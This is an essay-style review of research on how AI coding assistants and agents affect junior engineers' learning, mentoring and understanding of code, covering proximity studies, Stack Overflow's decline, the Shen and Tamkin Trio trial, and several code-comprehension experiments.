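A question can also teach the person who answers it. When the agent searched the payment code, it found that the refund code uses the same retry setting. The colleague who chose the setting four years ago may not know this, because somebody else may have written the refund code later, and won't learn it from the new hire if the new hire asks only the agent. If the two had discussed the discovery, they might have found a fault that neither would have noticed alone.

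When someone asks a colleague a question, others can benefit too. Someone at the next desk may overhear the answer, and a mentor who gets the same question from three newcomers learns that the documentation is missing something. Cornelißen (2026), in *Stack Overflow unter 1.000 Fragen im Monat*, argues that teams now write down fewer solutions because each person asks an agent separately, so five people may ask the same question and get five slightly different answers. Cornelißen offers no measurements of this, but it is plausible given how much agents' answers vary between attempts.

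The best evidence on what juniors gain from contact with colleagues comes from research on office seating. In *The Power of Proximity to Coworkers*, Emanuel, Harrington and Pallais (2026) followed software engineers at a large American company from 2019 to 2024. The company's main campus had two buildings several blocks apart, so some teams sat together while others were split. In an early version of the study, engineers in the same building as all their teammates received 22% more online feedback than engineers with distant teammates. Most of this advantage disappeared when the offices closed during the COVID-19 pandemic.

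Teams that sit together may differ from split teams in other ways, so the researchers compared how much each kind of team changed when the offices closed, a method economists call difference-in-differences. For example, engineers on teams that sit together might receive 10 comments a week on their code, and engineers on split teams might receive 8. If both receive 7 after the offices close, the first group has lost 3 comments and the second has lost 1. If the pandemic would otherwise have affected both groups equally, losing proximity caused the extra drop of 2 comments.

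The 2026 version also uses the company's return-to-office orders from 2022 and 2023. Combining both events, Emanuel and colleagues found that sitting near teammates increased feedback on code by 18.3% and improved code quality. The gains went mostly to younger engineers and those newer to the company, while experienced engineers wrote less code when they sat near teammates.

Sitting near colleagues also reduced engineers' pay rises at first but increased them in the long run, Emanuel and colleagues reported in an earlier version of their paper. They also found that a single distant teammate reduced feedback even among those who still sat together, possibly because teams move meetings online for everyone when one person cannot attend. Women gave and received more mentoring when near colleagues, so both the drawbacks and the benefits were larger for them.

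The main risk in the method is that something else changed at the same time and affected one kind of team more. For example, when the company ordered engineers back, more of them may have quit from split teams than from other teams. Such explanations are less likely because the two events moved people in opposite directions, so a coincidence would have to happen twice, with opposite effects. The improvement in code quality and the later pay rises suggest that juniors learned more, though the increase in feedback alone does not prove it.

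Applying the result to AI assistants takes some care, because distance makes every kind of contact harder, including unplanned conversations. An assistant leaves colleagues where they are and gives juniors another place to ask questions and get comments on their code. Juniors who switch to an assistant might therefore lose less than juniors whose team moves away. The finding about seniors applies more directly, because they have more time to write code when juniors stop asking them questions. A company will notice the extra code long before it notices that its juniors are learning less.

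### Copilot and the people who run open-source projects

Hoffmann and colleagues studied how an assistant changes the work of the people who get asked questions. Maintainers of open-source projects, whose code anyone can use and improve, write code and manage the project, which includes handling reported problems and other people's contributions. GitHub, which hosts many of these projects, gave some maintainers free access to Copilot, an assistant that at the time mainly suggested code as a programmer typed.

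*Generative AI and the Nature of Work* (Hoffmann, Boysel and colleagues, 2024) used two years of records, covering millions of activities, to compare maintainers whose projects were just above or just below the threshold for access to Copilot. The two groups should be almost identical except for that access.

Maintainers with Copilot spent a larger share of their activity on coding and a smaller share on managing their projects. They also worked more on their own and less with others, and explored more new things. These effects were greater for developers of lower ability. One of the researchers said in GitHub's *Inside the research* that the effects were strongest in the first year.

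Open-source maintainers act as senior engineers for newcomers to a project. If maintainers spend less time on other people's problems, newcomers may wait longer for help even if they ask as often as before. An AI assistant could therefore reduce contact between juniors and seniors, both because juniors have less need to ask and because seniors have work they prefer to answering questions.

The maintainers may have collaborated less because Copilot made coding faster, and so a better use of their time, rather than because they were avoiding people or replacing them with it. Some of the decline could also have come from developers exploring new projects. *Beyond productivity*, from the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, notes that they spent more time on projects unfamiliar to them, and people new to a project usually have few collaborators there.

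Many maintainers are volunteers who can choose what to work on, whereas a senior engineer at a company may have a duty to mentor. Two of the study's five researchers worked for Microsoft and GitHub, which sell Copilot, though reporting a decline in collaboration would not obviously help sales. The study also predates agents that can answer questions about a whole codebase, so it is better evidence of how seniors respond to faster coding than of where juniors take their questions.

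### The decline of Stack Overflow

Stack Overflow has the longest public record of programmers' questions. Cornelißen took these monthly totals from the site's own database in October 2026.

| Month | New questions |
|---|---|
| March 2014 (the peak) | 207,169 |
| November 2022 (launch of ChatGPT) | 109,120 |
| December 2024 | 17,915 |
| December 2025 | 4,166 |
| June 2026 | 1,705 |
| August 2026 | 1,019 |
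| September 2026 | 969 |

The database leaves out deleted questions, so the monthly totals shrink over time. Counts of questions from July 2026, made on different dates, were 1,442, 1,304 and 1,175. Older months have had longer to shrink, so the true decline is probably steeper than the table shows.

Questions on Stack Overflow had already fallen by 47% before ChatGPT appeared, so AI cannot be the only cause. Huxiu's *Stack Overflow快死了，新提问竟比内测时还少* (2026) attributes the decline to strict moderation from 2014 onwards, when the site closed or marked down nearly half of new users' questions. The site had also accumulated more than 24 million questions, and a programmer who finds an existing answer doesn't need to ask.

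These causes cannot easily explain the speed of the later fall. If questions had kept declining at their average rate from 2014 to 2022, there would have been about 82,000 in September 2026. AI assistants are the most obvious reason for the difference, but the decline may also have reinforced itself. The News International's *AI is driving experts away from online communities, research finds* (2026) reports that Kenny Ching of the University of Auckland tracked 24,304 contributors over 17 months and found that those with high reputations withdrew at an accelerating rate. When experts leave, questions are more likely to go unanswered, and people have less reason to post them.

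Almost all of these were how-to questions, because programmers usually can't post a company's private code on a public site. The figures are therefore strong evidence that how-to questions have left a public forum, but they show almost nothing about how many system and "why" questions colleagues receive.

The decline fits the prediction by Acemoglu and colleagues that people will publish fewer answers when AI can advise them privately, but it doesn't show that the total stock of knowledge is shrinking. The old answers are still online, and AI models got much of their programming knowledge from them. In a reply quoted in Slashdot's *Stack Overflow* (2026), Stack Overflow's head of community argues that critics mistake a change in how people reach knowledge for its disappearance, and says developers now ask more advanced questions and visit the site to check what AI tells them. In the company's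 survey, 64% of respondents visited less for simple questions, while 16% visited more often to check the sources of AI answers. The company sells its archive to AI developers, so it has an interest in describing the archive as active.

Juniors can now ask an assistant, without embarrassment, questions that the site would once have closed as duplicates. However, they no longer have an up-to-date record of other beginners' mistakes, with dates, objections and comments warning that a solution stopped working in a later version. The site still covers the tools of 2014 well, but a junior who gets a strange error from a library released in 2026 is unlikely to find a question about it there.

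## A randomized trial of developers learning a new library

To test whether junior engineers learn as much with an AI assistant as without one, researchers can decide at random who gets an assistant. Counts of questions don't measure learning, and comparing engineers who use assistants with those who don't is unreliable because the two groups may differ in skill or motivation.

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports a randomized trial in which 52 developers learned a programming library. Shen did the work in a fellowship programme run by Anthropic, where Tamkin works. Anthropic sells AI assistants, so it had little commercial reason to look for harm to learning.

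### Two tasks and a quiz

The library, Trio, is used for asynchronous programming in Python, which lets a program do several things at once. A payment job that charges a thousand cards one after another spends most of its time waiting for the bank. An asynchronous version can send the next charge while waiting for a reply to the last one. Engineers often learn this kind of programming at work, and Trio is less well known than asyncio, Python's standard library for it.

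After a short warm-up without AI, participants had 35 minutes for two tasks. The first was to write a timer that printed every passing second while other functions ran, and the second was to write a function that retrieved records and handled missing ones. Everyone had instructions, starter code, a brief explanation of the concepts and access to web search. Half also had a chat assistant running on OpenAI's GPT-4o, which had access to their code and could write a correct solution to both tasks if asked.

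Everyone then took a quiz without AI. Its 14 questions, worth 27 points, covered seven Trio concepts and required participants to explain ideas, say what code did or find bugs. Shen and Tamkin left out code writing because syntax errors would have affected the scores. They registered their grading rubric in advance, so they could not adjust it to suit the results. According to Anthropic, participants knew a quiz would follow but were encouraged to work as quickly as possible. Each received $150 regardless of how well they did.

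### Controls who secretly used AI

The trial depended on the control group working without AI, but in the first two of four pilot studies, some of the controls used it anyway. In the first pilot, with 39 people, 35% of the controls used AI. In the second, with 107, about 25% did so despite explicit warnings. Some people also used AI on the quiz.

When members of the control group secretly use AI, the two groups become more alike. If 35% of controls used AI and learned no more than the AI group, a true gap of 17 percentage points would be measured as 11. Shen and Tamkin switched to another recruitment platform, where they could record participants' screens, and found no cheating in the two pilots they ran there. Online experiments without screen recordings may underestimate the effect of AI on learning.

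In the third pilot, participants scrolled between quiz questions to work out one answer from another, so the researchers split the quiz across several pages. They also cut the number of tasks from five to two, because AI users could finish more tasks and so see more concepts.

In the fourth pilot, with 20 people, the AI group worked faster but did much worse on the quiz, with an effect size of 1.7. Only 60% of the control group finished both tasks, and several lost time on ordinary Python, such as formatting text. Shen and Tamkin therefore added hints about Python syntax for the main trial. They planned it around an effect half as large, 0.85, because effects measured in small pilots are often too large.

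### Lower scores and little time saved

In the main trial, the AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the control group 67%. The effect size was 0.738 (p = 0.010). If AI made no difference, a gap at least this large would arise by chance in about one trial in a hundred. If scores follow a bell curve, about 77% of people who worked without AI would beat the AI group's average. But with 26 people in each group, the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 1.3.

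The AI group scored 50% and the control group 67%, a gap of 17 percentage points. Reports often describe the AI group's score as 17% lower, but it was about a quarter lower. Shen and Tamkin also give the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, which is closer to 15 percentage points. Either gap would be a serious loss for one short session.

The groups differed slightly at the start. The AI group was slightly faster in the warm-up, but adjusting for this hardly changed the effect. However, six people in the control group and only three in the AI group got full marks on a five-question check of what they already knew about asynchronous programming, so chance differences between the groups may account for part of the gap.

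The AI group finished about two minutes sooner on average, a difference that could be due to chance. This is only weak evidence that assistants don't save time. Four people in the control group had not finished the second task when their 35 minutes ran out, whereas everyone in the AI group had. AI users had also been clearly faster in the fourth pilot, before the researchers added the syntax hints. Engineers rarely get such hints in ordinary work, so an assistant would probably save them more time than it did in the trial.

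Nine AI users also chose the slower method of typing out the assistant's code by hand, while nine others pasted it. Goedecke, in *How does AI impact skill formation?*, estimates that, excluding people who spent most of their time retyping, the AI group was about 25% faster. That somewhat overstates the time saved, since dropping the slowest people from only one group will always make that group look faster. The retypers scored no better on the quiz than those who pasted, which suggests that time spent handling code teaches little unless people think about it.

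Goedecke also argues that people who learn less from each task may still learn more overall if they complete more tasks. The AI group scored about 75% as high as the control group, so it would have to complete about a third more tasks in the same time to catch up. Saving two minutes in 25 would allow only about 9% more. A third is likely an underestimate, because 38 of the 52 participants had used asyncio before and could probably have answered some questions before they started. A coding agent might save enough time for AI users to catch up, provided they still learned something from each task.

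### Learning from errors

The groups' scores differed most on debugging questions and least on questions about reading code. Shen and Tamkin think the control group became better at debugging because they had more errors to fix. The median number of errors during the tasks was three in the control group and one in the AI group.

Many errors were typing mistakes, but others involved Trio's central ideas. To run the function `charge` alongside others, a programmer has to give Trio the function itself, written `charge`. Writing `charge()` calls the function and gives Trio the result, which causes an error. A developer in the control group who made this mistake had to work out the difference, which is close to what the quiz tested. A developer using AI might never have thought about the difference if the assistant wrote the line correctly.

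The explanation is plausible, but the researchers did not vary how many errors people met, and they had not planned to compare types of question. *Reviewing "How AI Impacts Skill Formation"*, a detailed critique by a software developer, notes that the people who kept using AI to debug met plenty of errors and had the lowest scores. But they gave those errors to the assistant to solve, so their low scores are consistent with the idea that people learn from solving errors themselves.

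New hires learning a codebase spend much of their time reading other people's code, the skill in which the groups differed least. The loss from using an assistant might therefore be smaller for them, except when they have to find out why something broke.

### Six ways of using the assistant

AI users made 79 queries asking for explanations and 51 asking for code. Of the 25 whose screen recordings were available, 21 asked for at least one explanation and 16 had the assistant write code. Shen and Tamkin watched the recordings and sorted 24 people into six patterns of AI use.

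| Pattern | What people did | People | Average minutes | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generation, then comprehension | Had AI write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 | 86% |
| Code with explanation | Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Conceptual questions only | Asked about ideas, wrote the code and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 22 | 65% |
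| Delegation | Had AI write all the code | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Growing reliance | Began with a question or two, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Repeated AI debugging | Kept asking AI to fix or check their code | 4 | 31 | 24% |

In the AI group, the 12 people in the three low-scoring groups averaged about 33%, while the 12 in the three high-scoring groups averaged about 69%, close to the controls' 67%. The AI group's poor overall result therefore came almost entirely from half its members.

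Developers who asked only conceptual questions scored 65%, close to the controls' average. Asking for explanations seems to have preserved learning but did not visibly improve it. The number of questions had no clear relation to quiz scores, although people who asked a larger share of their questions about debugging tended to score lower. A manager who only counted a junior's questions to an assistant would learn little about whether the junior understood the answers.

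The delegators and the two top scorers began in almost the same way, by having the assistant write the code, but the top scorers then asked questions about it. In the payment job, the equivalent would be letting an agent change the retry limit and then asking how that affects refunds. The habit is appealing to recommend, but the trial's evidence for it comes from only two people.

### Good questions or good developers

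Participants were randomly assigned access to the assistant, but they chose how to use it. Fan (2026) points out in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, a review of similar experiments, that stronger or more motivated learners may be the ones who choose to ask for explanations. Someone who already understands asynchronous programming may need to ask only a few conceptual questions and would do well on the quiz anyway. Others may have kept asking the assistant to fix their code because they didn't understand it, in which case poor understanding caused this pattern of use rather than resulting from it.

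The check of prior knowledge could help separate these explanations, but Shen and Tamkin report it only for the AI and control groups, not for the six patterns. Anthropic says the analysis does not show that the patterns caused the scores.

If the high scorers were stronger developers, even the claim that asking preserved their learning is doubtful. Random assignment should have put a similar number of strong developers in the control group, and the better half of that group must have averaged more than 67%. The AI users who scored 69% may therefore have learned less than they would have without AI.

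The groups are also tiny, and *Vibe Coding* (2026), an academic review, considers them too small to provide meaningful evidence on their own. Individual scores typically lay about 21 percentage points from their group's average, so the average of seven people could easily be 15 points too high or too low. The 65% average for conceptual questions is compatible with a real benefit, no effect or a substantial loss.

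The clean split between high and low scorers also calls for some caution. With scores this spread out, ranking 24 people by score and dividing them in half would produce a gap of a little over 30 points between the halves. Grouping them by how they used the assistant produced a gap of 36 points. How people use an assistant may matter a great deal, or the researchers may have been influenced by the scores when they drew the groups. They do not report whether they sorted people before looking at the scores.

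An earlier 10-week experiment by Jošt, Taneski and Karakatič, described in InfoQ's *Anthropic Study*, found something similar among 32 undergraduates learning React, a library for building web pages. Students who used AI more to write or debug code got lower grades, while using it for explanations had no significant negative relation to grades. These relations don't show cause either, since weaker students may have needed more help with their code.

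### Most participants were not beginners

Of the 52 participants, 29 had been coding for seven years or more, 19 for four to six years, and only four for one to three. InfoQ nevertheless calls them both "52 junior engineers" and "mostly junior". The description seems to come from Anthropic, which also calls them "mostly junior" in its summary of the trial.

Most participants were between 25 and 35 and worked as professional or freelance developers. All had used Python for more than a year but were new to Trio. Years of coding can include time before employment, so someone who began programming at 16 could have seven years' experience and still be in a first job.

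We therefore learn little from the trial about whether beginners lose more or less than experienced developers. Research on worked examples suggests that beginners might gain more from good explanations, but they may also find it harder to know what to ask. sicpers.info's *Opinionated Read* suggests that the least experienced participants saved a lot of time with AI and learned no less. But that group had only two people with AI and two without, so one unusual person could have produced the result.

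The same critique pointed out that the table of participants' experience did not add up to two groups of 26. Shen and Tamkin corrected typing errors in that table a few days after publication. The percentages in the original table fit groups of 26 and give the same totals for each level of experience.

### How far the trial resembles work

Both groups had instructions to work quickly, but only the AI group could do so by having the AI do the work. One AI user admitted getting "lazy" and reading the introduction to Trio less closely. Another wanted to understand the library better but felt there was no time. Participants also had no reason to expect to use Trio again. A junior engineer who will have to fix the code next month has more reason to learn how it works, though a manager's deadline may have much the same effect as the instruction to work quickly.

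The most serious objection in *Reviewing "How AI Impacts Skill Formation"* is that the trial compared developers who had tools with developers who had none. Participants worked on a job-interview website that apparently lacked normal code editor features, such as line completion. The chat assistant partly made up for this, but the control group had no substitute. The critique concludes that the groups' conditions differed too much for the trial to show anything about AI and learning.

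Struggling with a poor editor takes attention away from Trio, which should have lowered the controls' scores, yet they scored higher than the AI users. A stronger objection is that a good editor catches some mistakes before the program runs, so controls with normal tools might have met fewer errors and learned less from them. The gap between AI users and engineers with ordinary tools could then be smaller than 17 points.

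Participants took the quiz minutes after the tasks, so it measured immediate learning rather than what they would know months later. An early test can mislead. In Roediger and Karpicke's memory experiment, it favoured the easier method, but in this trial the AI users already scored lower. Psychologists who study effort and memory would expect the gap to widen, but Shen and Tamkin did not test anyone again.

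Goedecke questions the choice of GPT-4o, which was already old at the time. But GPT-4o could solve both tasks completely, so a stronger model would not have let participants delegate more of the work. A stronger model might have given better explanations, which would matter most to participants who asked for them.

Shen and Tamkin expect coding agents to reduce learning more than the chat assistant in their trial did. Participants had to work out what to ask the assistant, and some spent up to six minutes writing one query. Shen and Tamkin think this effort may help people learn, and they call their setting a lower bound on how much thinking people hand over to AI. Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026), in *(Im)Paired Programming*, later found that students understood their own code less well after using an agent than after using a restricted chatbot.

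The choice of library also limits how far the result applies. Trio is public and well documented, so participants' questions about it were mostly how-to questions. Nobody had to trace a customer's order through thousands of lines of private code or find out why a colleague chose three retries.

The blog post *skill tax of ai coding* raises the most important objection for juniors who used to ask colleagues, which is that the control group had nobody to ask. In a workplace, an engineer who doesn't use AI would often get help from a senior colleague, who might explain the idea behind an error or might just fix it without explaining. Shen and Tamkin's result suggests that developers learn less with an assistant than on their own, but they did not compare an assistant with a person.

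### Later experiments

Nobody appears to have repeated the trial with the same tasks and quiz. The closest later experiment, *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Oertel, Klünder and Hebig, 2026), tested how well 35 students, academics and professional developers understood code they had just produced. Each participant wrote one short Java program by hand, wrote another with a chat assistant, and only read the description of a third. The researchers varied which program went with which condition and did not tell participants that a comprehension test would follow.

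The researchers then planted bugs in all three programs and asked participants to find them. Participants found 88.5% of the bugs in code they had written by hand, 80% in code they had written with AI, and 66.9% in the program they had never seen. They missed bugs about 1.7 times as often in the AI-assisted code as in their own. They said they had found 59% of the bugs in their own code by remembering the original, compared with 34% for the AI-assisted code.

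Each person worked both with and without AI, so differences in ability between people matter less than in the Trio trial. Oertel and colleagues combined speed and accuracy into the time taken per bug, and on this measure the difference between the two kinds of code was barely statistically significant (p = 0.043). The test may also have measured memory more than understanding.

AI saved much more time here than in the Trio trial. Participants took about 14 and a half minutes to write a program with it and nearly 25 without. Searching the AI-assisted code for bugs took only half a minute longer, so they still saved about ten minutes on programs this small. However, a missed bug could take far more than ten minutes to put right if it charged customers twice.

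People who kept more of the assistant's code and copied more of the task description into their prompts took longer to find each bug. This resembles the difference between delegators and questioners in the Trio trial and has the same weakness, because participants again chose how to work. Many also failed to notice the difference in how well they understood the two programs. Of 33 participants who rated their understanding of both, 18 gave them the same rating.

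Experiments in other subjects have had mixed results. Fan describes several trials by Liu and colleagues, with 1,222 participants in total, in which AI help made people perform worse once they no longer had it, mainly those who had asked for solutions instead of hints. But Contractor and Reyes found that access to an assistant raised unaided test scores among 211 people, with an effect size of 0.27. Those who used it to explain concepts gained the most. This is some evidence that asking AI can improve learning, not just preserve it, though these participants also chose how to use the assistant.

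*A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (2026) pooled many studies and found that, in programming, AI significantly raised students' scores only when they could still use it during the test. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) reports changes in how people practise for programming contests that are consistent with wider use of AI, but it cannot show that AI caused them. It relies on Shen and Tamkin's trial for causal evidence, so it does not independently confirm their result.

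## Experiments on understanding existing code

The developers in the Trio trial were learning a public library, but a junior engineer spends much of the first year changing code that other people wrote. Several research teams have tested how well people understand a program after working on it with AI. The programs ranged from 30 to 67,000 lines, and the largest experiment had 54 participants.

### What developers asked an agent and what they could explain

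*Beyond the Prompt* (Qiao, Haque and Hundhausen, 2026) compared what developers asked a coding agent with what they did while it worked and what they could explain afterwards. It is the closest experiment to the case of a newcomer questioning an agent about a codebase, but its ten participants were not juniors. They averaged 6.5 years of professional experience and used AI coding tools every day.

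None of the participants had seen the codebase, a private web application for recording golf rounds with about 67,000 lines of code in 363 files. Each used GitHub Copilot, working as an agent with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, to add a form for setting up tournaments. The work had six steps and 136 automated tests, and participants had to pass all of a step's tests before starting the next. A session could last up to two and a quarter hours.

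The researchers sorted the participants' 380 prompts using 37 labels, which recorded what a prompt was about, what information it gave the agent, what limits it set and how it steered the work. A separate label recorded whether the prompt asked the agent to check its work. Three AI models labelled every prompt independently, and a label counted if two of them agreed. The researchers rewrote disputed definitions and had the models start again until they agreed closely, so the labels may fit these prompts better than new ones. The researchers also timed what participants did on screen, such as writing prompts, reading code or watching the agent.

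To measure understanding, an interviewer asked participants how they had approached each task and how their solution worked. The same three models graded the first answer from 0 to 3 and the second from 0 to 4, checking the second against the participant's code. A developer who gave the wrong trigger for a feature got 1 point for the second answer, and a 4 required correctly explaining several mechanisms. The first two tasks together were worth 14 points.

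Qiao, Haque and Hundhausen then split the participants at the midpoint of each measure. Eight were in the upper half on both or the lower half on both.

| Participants | Tests passed (of 136) | Understanding (of 14) | Prompts asking the agent to check its work | Time spent watching the agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four in the upper half on both | 104.5 | 10.8 | 17.4% | 24.7% |
| Four in the lower half on both | 43.5 | 8.5 | 20.0% | 11.3% |
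| One who passed many tests but explained nothing | 112 | 0 | 29.5% | 11.7% |
| One who passed few tests but explained them well | 31 | 10 | 6.5% | 38.0% |

The developer who scored 0 told the interviewer, "No understanding; I didn't really look at any files." Yet this developer had asked the agent to inspect or explain something in about a quarter of their prompts. In the Trio trial, people who asked for explanations mostly did well on the quiz, but this developer may have used the explanations only to decide what to type next.

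The five participants with higher understanding asked the agent to check its work less often than the others did, and spent more of their time watching it (about 27%, compared with 11% for the others). Watching an agent search files and run commands can show which parts of the codebase a change touches, so a newcomer might learn from it. But participants may not have been paying attention whenever the agent's window was open, and developers who already understood the work may have found the agent easier to follow. Participants rarely read the code directly. The four who did well on both measures spent 1.5% of their time on it.

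Splitting the participants at the midpoint makes the groups look more different than they were, since the four lower scorers were only 2.3 points behind the four higher ones. Nearly half the marks were for describing how the work had gone, which takes little knowledge of the code. Nobody worked without the agent, so the study cannot show whether the agent helped or harmed understanding. The interviews also covered only the participants' own changes, so someone could have scored 14 while knowing nothing about the rest of the application.

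### How researchers measure understanding

Researchers cannot observe understanding directly, so they set a task that should require it. In *On the Reliability of Code Comprehension Proxies*, Arvan, De Silva and colleagues (2026) counted how many earlier studies used each kind of task. Participants answered questions about code in 37 studies and predicted a program's output in 30. Only nine had them find a bug and only four had them extend the code, although new hires often do both.

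Arvan and colleagues then tested which measures of code difficulty are reliable. Five senior engineers ranked eight pieces of code by how hard they were to understand, read anonymous summaries of each other's views, and revised their rankings over three rounds. Next, 44 students worked on the same code, which gave 14 measures to compare with the engineers' ranking.

The engineers' ranking most closely matched the time students took to answer questions about what a program would do with a given input. It also matched the correctness of those answers fairly well, but it matched students' own ratings and written summaries only weakly. Results on questions about syntax, such as how many loops the code contains, had either almost no relation to the ranking or an inverse one.

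For the payment job, a good question would be what happens to an order if the first two charges fail and the third succeeds, while a poor one would be how many functions the file contains.

This research ranked pieces of code by difficulty rather than people by understanding, so a question that separates easy code from hard code may not separate an engineer who knows the payment job from one who does not. The findings are still a reason to give more weight to questions about what a program will do than to questions about what it looks like, and to be somewhat cautious about the spoken explanations that Qiao, Haque and Hundhausen graded.

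About 90% of code comprehension studies from 2010 to 2019 included students. Arvan and colleagues consider it a flaw to apply such results to professionals without further evidence, because experienced engineers go straight to the relevant parts of a program while novices tend to read it from top to bottom. The problem is smaller for research on junior engineers, who were often students a few months earlier.

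### Copilot in an unfamiliar codebase

Another experiment by some of the same researchers did include work without AI. Qiao, Shihab and colleagues (2026) had 15 graduate students add two similar features to a 3,818-line sports application, the first without AI and the second with Copilot. Students had up to 30 minutes for each feature and took a ten-minute quiz after each.

The quiz had eight questions, worth 15 points. Some asked which files a change would affect or where to look for the cause of a bug. Others asked how the application would behave if someone removed a block of code, and one asked students to explain how three functions worked together.

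With Copilot, students finished the first part of the feature in about ten and a half minutes on average, compared with 21 without it. They also passed an average of 7.2 of the 13 tests with Copilot and 4.2 without it. Their average quiz scores hardly changed (7.27 with Copilot and 7.86 without, p = 0.59). Eight students scored lower with Copilot and seven scored higher.

Everyone used Copilot second, when they already knew the application, which may explain some of the extra speed. That familiarity should also have raised their second quiz score, so the lack of any improvement could hide a small loss from using Copilot. But students may have been tired by the second quiz, and nobody had told them to try to understand the code.

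Ten of the 15 participants said Copilot had not helped them understand the codebase. One used it to search the code but not to explain it. Another passed all 13 tests by pasting in Copilot's first solution and scored 5 on the quiz. A third felt "out of the loop" because Copilot supplied whole functions without discussing what it had changed.

Qiao, Shihab and colleagues also looked for a link between how much Copilot improved a student's work and how the student's understanding changed. Students whose test results improved most tended to get worse at predicting what removing code would do (a correlation of −0.57, where −1 is a perfect inverse relation and 0 is none) and better at saying where a change belonged (0.50). This pattern would be expected if students decided what to change and used Copilot to work out how. But neither correlation was statistically significant after the researchers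 corrected for testing five kinds of question.

Students' scores were more clearly related to how they worked with Copilot. The eight with higher scores switched from writing code to inspecting it 10.8 times on average, compared with 2.3 times for the other seven. They also spent about twice as large a share of their time writing code, and 8% of their time reading Copilot's responses, compared with 24% for the others. In the golf study, by contrast, participants who spent more time watching the agent explained their work better. Watching an agent differs from reading a response because the agent's actions lead the viewer through the codebase, while a response may contain only the finished code. As in the Trio trial, participants in both studies chose how to work, so neither study shows that these habits improve understanding.

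### Getting stuck with ChatGPT

Anderson, Vaz Pereira and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT*, studied people much closer to junior engineers. Their ten participants were advanced students who had worked as junior developers for an average of 2.6 years. Each had to repair the user registration feature of an online shop with 35,000 lines of code in 227 files, and the repair required changes to five of them. The researchers wrote the instructions as if they came from a team lead. Five participants, chosen at random, could use ChatGPT (GPT-4o) and the web, while the others could use only the web.

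Three people with ChatGPT and one without it finished the repair. If ChatGPT had made no difference, at least three of the four finishers would still have been in the ChatGPT group by chance about one time in four, so the result is weak evidence that ChatGPT helped.

The researchers rated each person's understanding from their answers to questions and a sketch of the system. Each group had one high, three medium and one low rating. Of the people rated medium, two of the three with ChatGPT finished, but none of the three without it did. ChatGPT may have let people complete a repair they only partly understood.

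ChatGPT didn't noticeably shorten the work of understanding the code. People with it spent 69% of their time on that work, and people without it spent 67%. The fastest participant had no AI and took 29 minutes. This person began by trying out the registration page and tracing what happened through the code, which later helped them work out what data an unfamiliar function had to return.

Nine of the ten participants got stuck at some point, and ChatGPT both caused and solved such problems. One participant misunderstood how the web page communicated with the rest of the program and included the mistake in their prompts. ChatGPT based its suggestions on this mistake, and the participant never finished. In another case, ChatGPT misidentified the purpose of a piece of code, and the participant spent an hour looking for the resulting fault.

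ChatGPT could also correct a misunderstanding. One participant changed the wrong function and reported the error, and ChatGPT repeated its original advice until the participant saw the mistake. Another did not believe ChatGPT's explanation of a database error, added print statements to check it, and found that it was right. An experienced colleague could also have helped in all these cases, and might have noticed the first participant's mistaken assumption.

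The same ten researchers published another study in 2026, with 21 participants. According to Oertel and colleagues, it found no major difference in understanding between people with and without AI. However, participants who let the AI steer their work did well only while they had it. Because the two studies share authors, this is weaker confirmation than a separate team's result would be.

### Agents compared with a restricted chatbot

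Balepur and colleagues ran the largest of these experiments, with 54 computer science students. It tested how well people understood code they had just produced rather than inherited. It is still relevant to existing code, because someone using an agent also starts with a program they did not write.

Students had 50 minutes to build a web version of a game similar to noughts and crosses, played on a five-by-five board. A randomly chosen half had an agent that edited their files directly. The other half had a chatbot that could not see their code and gave only short, generic examples. Both tools used the same model, GPT-4.1. An ordinary chat assistant would have written the whole game on request, so the experiment mainly compares letting AI write the code to writing it oneself with some help. It doesn't show that switching from a coding agent to ChatGPT would protect understanding.

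Students with the agent finished sooner and met more of the requirements. Everyone then answered 12 questions about their own code while seeing only short extracts of it. Agent users scored much lower, with an effect size above 0.80.

The gap varied greatly with the kind of question. When students had to pick their own code from two versions that did the same thing, agent users were right 59% of the time and chatbot users 96%, where guessing would have given 50%. Agent users scored 63% and chatbot users 86% on the purpose of a piece of code, and 70% and 79% on remembering which names appeared in it. The groups scored nearly the same, 74% and 75%, on predicting how the game would behave after a change to the code.

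Predicting the effect of a change is probably the most important of these abilities for an engineer, and it is close to what Naur meant by having a theory of a program. Of the two explanations Balepur and colleagues mention for the scores on prediction questions, the more likely seems to be that agent users understood how the game behaved but not how the code achieved it. The other, that the questions may have been too easy, doesn't fit the scores well, since chatbot users did worse on them than on any other kind. With so few students, though, the true gap on these questions could have been 15 points or more in either direction.

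A manager would have had trouble seeing the difference from the finished games. Among chatbot users, students who had scored higher on a web programming test also built better games. Among agent users, nearly everyone built a good game, but those with stronger skills still understood their code better.

Agent users who pasted the task's requirements into their prompts averaged 65% on the questions, compared with 74% for those who translated them into technical terms. The seven who accepted the agent's edits file by file averaged 78%, while the six who let edits through by sending another prompt averaged 62%. The seven had also scored higher on the earlier skills test, and they still averaged less than the chatbot users.

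Students realised that they understood less with the agent but preferred it anyway. Their ratings of their own understanding broadly matched their scores. In the experiment by Oertel and colleagues, by contrast, many participants did not notice the difference. The loss may be more obvious with an agent because it can take over nearly everything.

### How better code and weaker understanding can cancel out

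After the questions, students had 20 minutes to extend their own game with a new way to win, coloured symbols and a reset button. Everyone now had only the restricted chatbot. The two groups did about equally well, even though agent users had recognised little of their code.

Balepur and colleagues explain this with a path model, which splits a difference between groups into separate routes. Each route is worth the amount the agent changed something, multiplied by how much that thing mattered later. For example, if the agent raised the quality of the first game by 30 points, and each of those points added 0.6 to the extension score, that route would be worth 18 points. The actual estimates, in percentage points of the extension score, were:

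better starting code (+17.7) + weaker understanding (−20.4) + everything else (+6.5) = +3.8

Agent users began with a game that mostly worked, which made adding features easier, but knowing less about where those features should go made it harder. One student said that comments in the agent's code showed where to add things, but that it was harder to understand everything because they hadn't fully reviewed the code.

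Something similar could happen with the payment job. An agent might write a tidy version with the retry limit in one clearly named setting. A new hire could then change the limit in a minute without knowing that refunds use it too. Someone who had written a messier version by hand would take longer to make the change but would remember that refunds use the limit. A company that counted only completed changes might see no difference between the two people.

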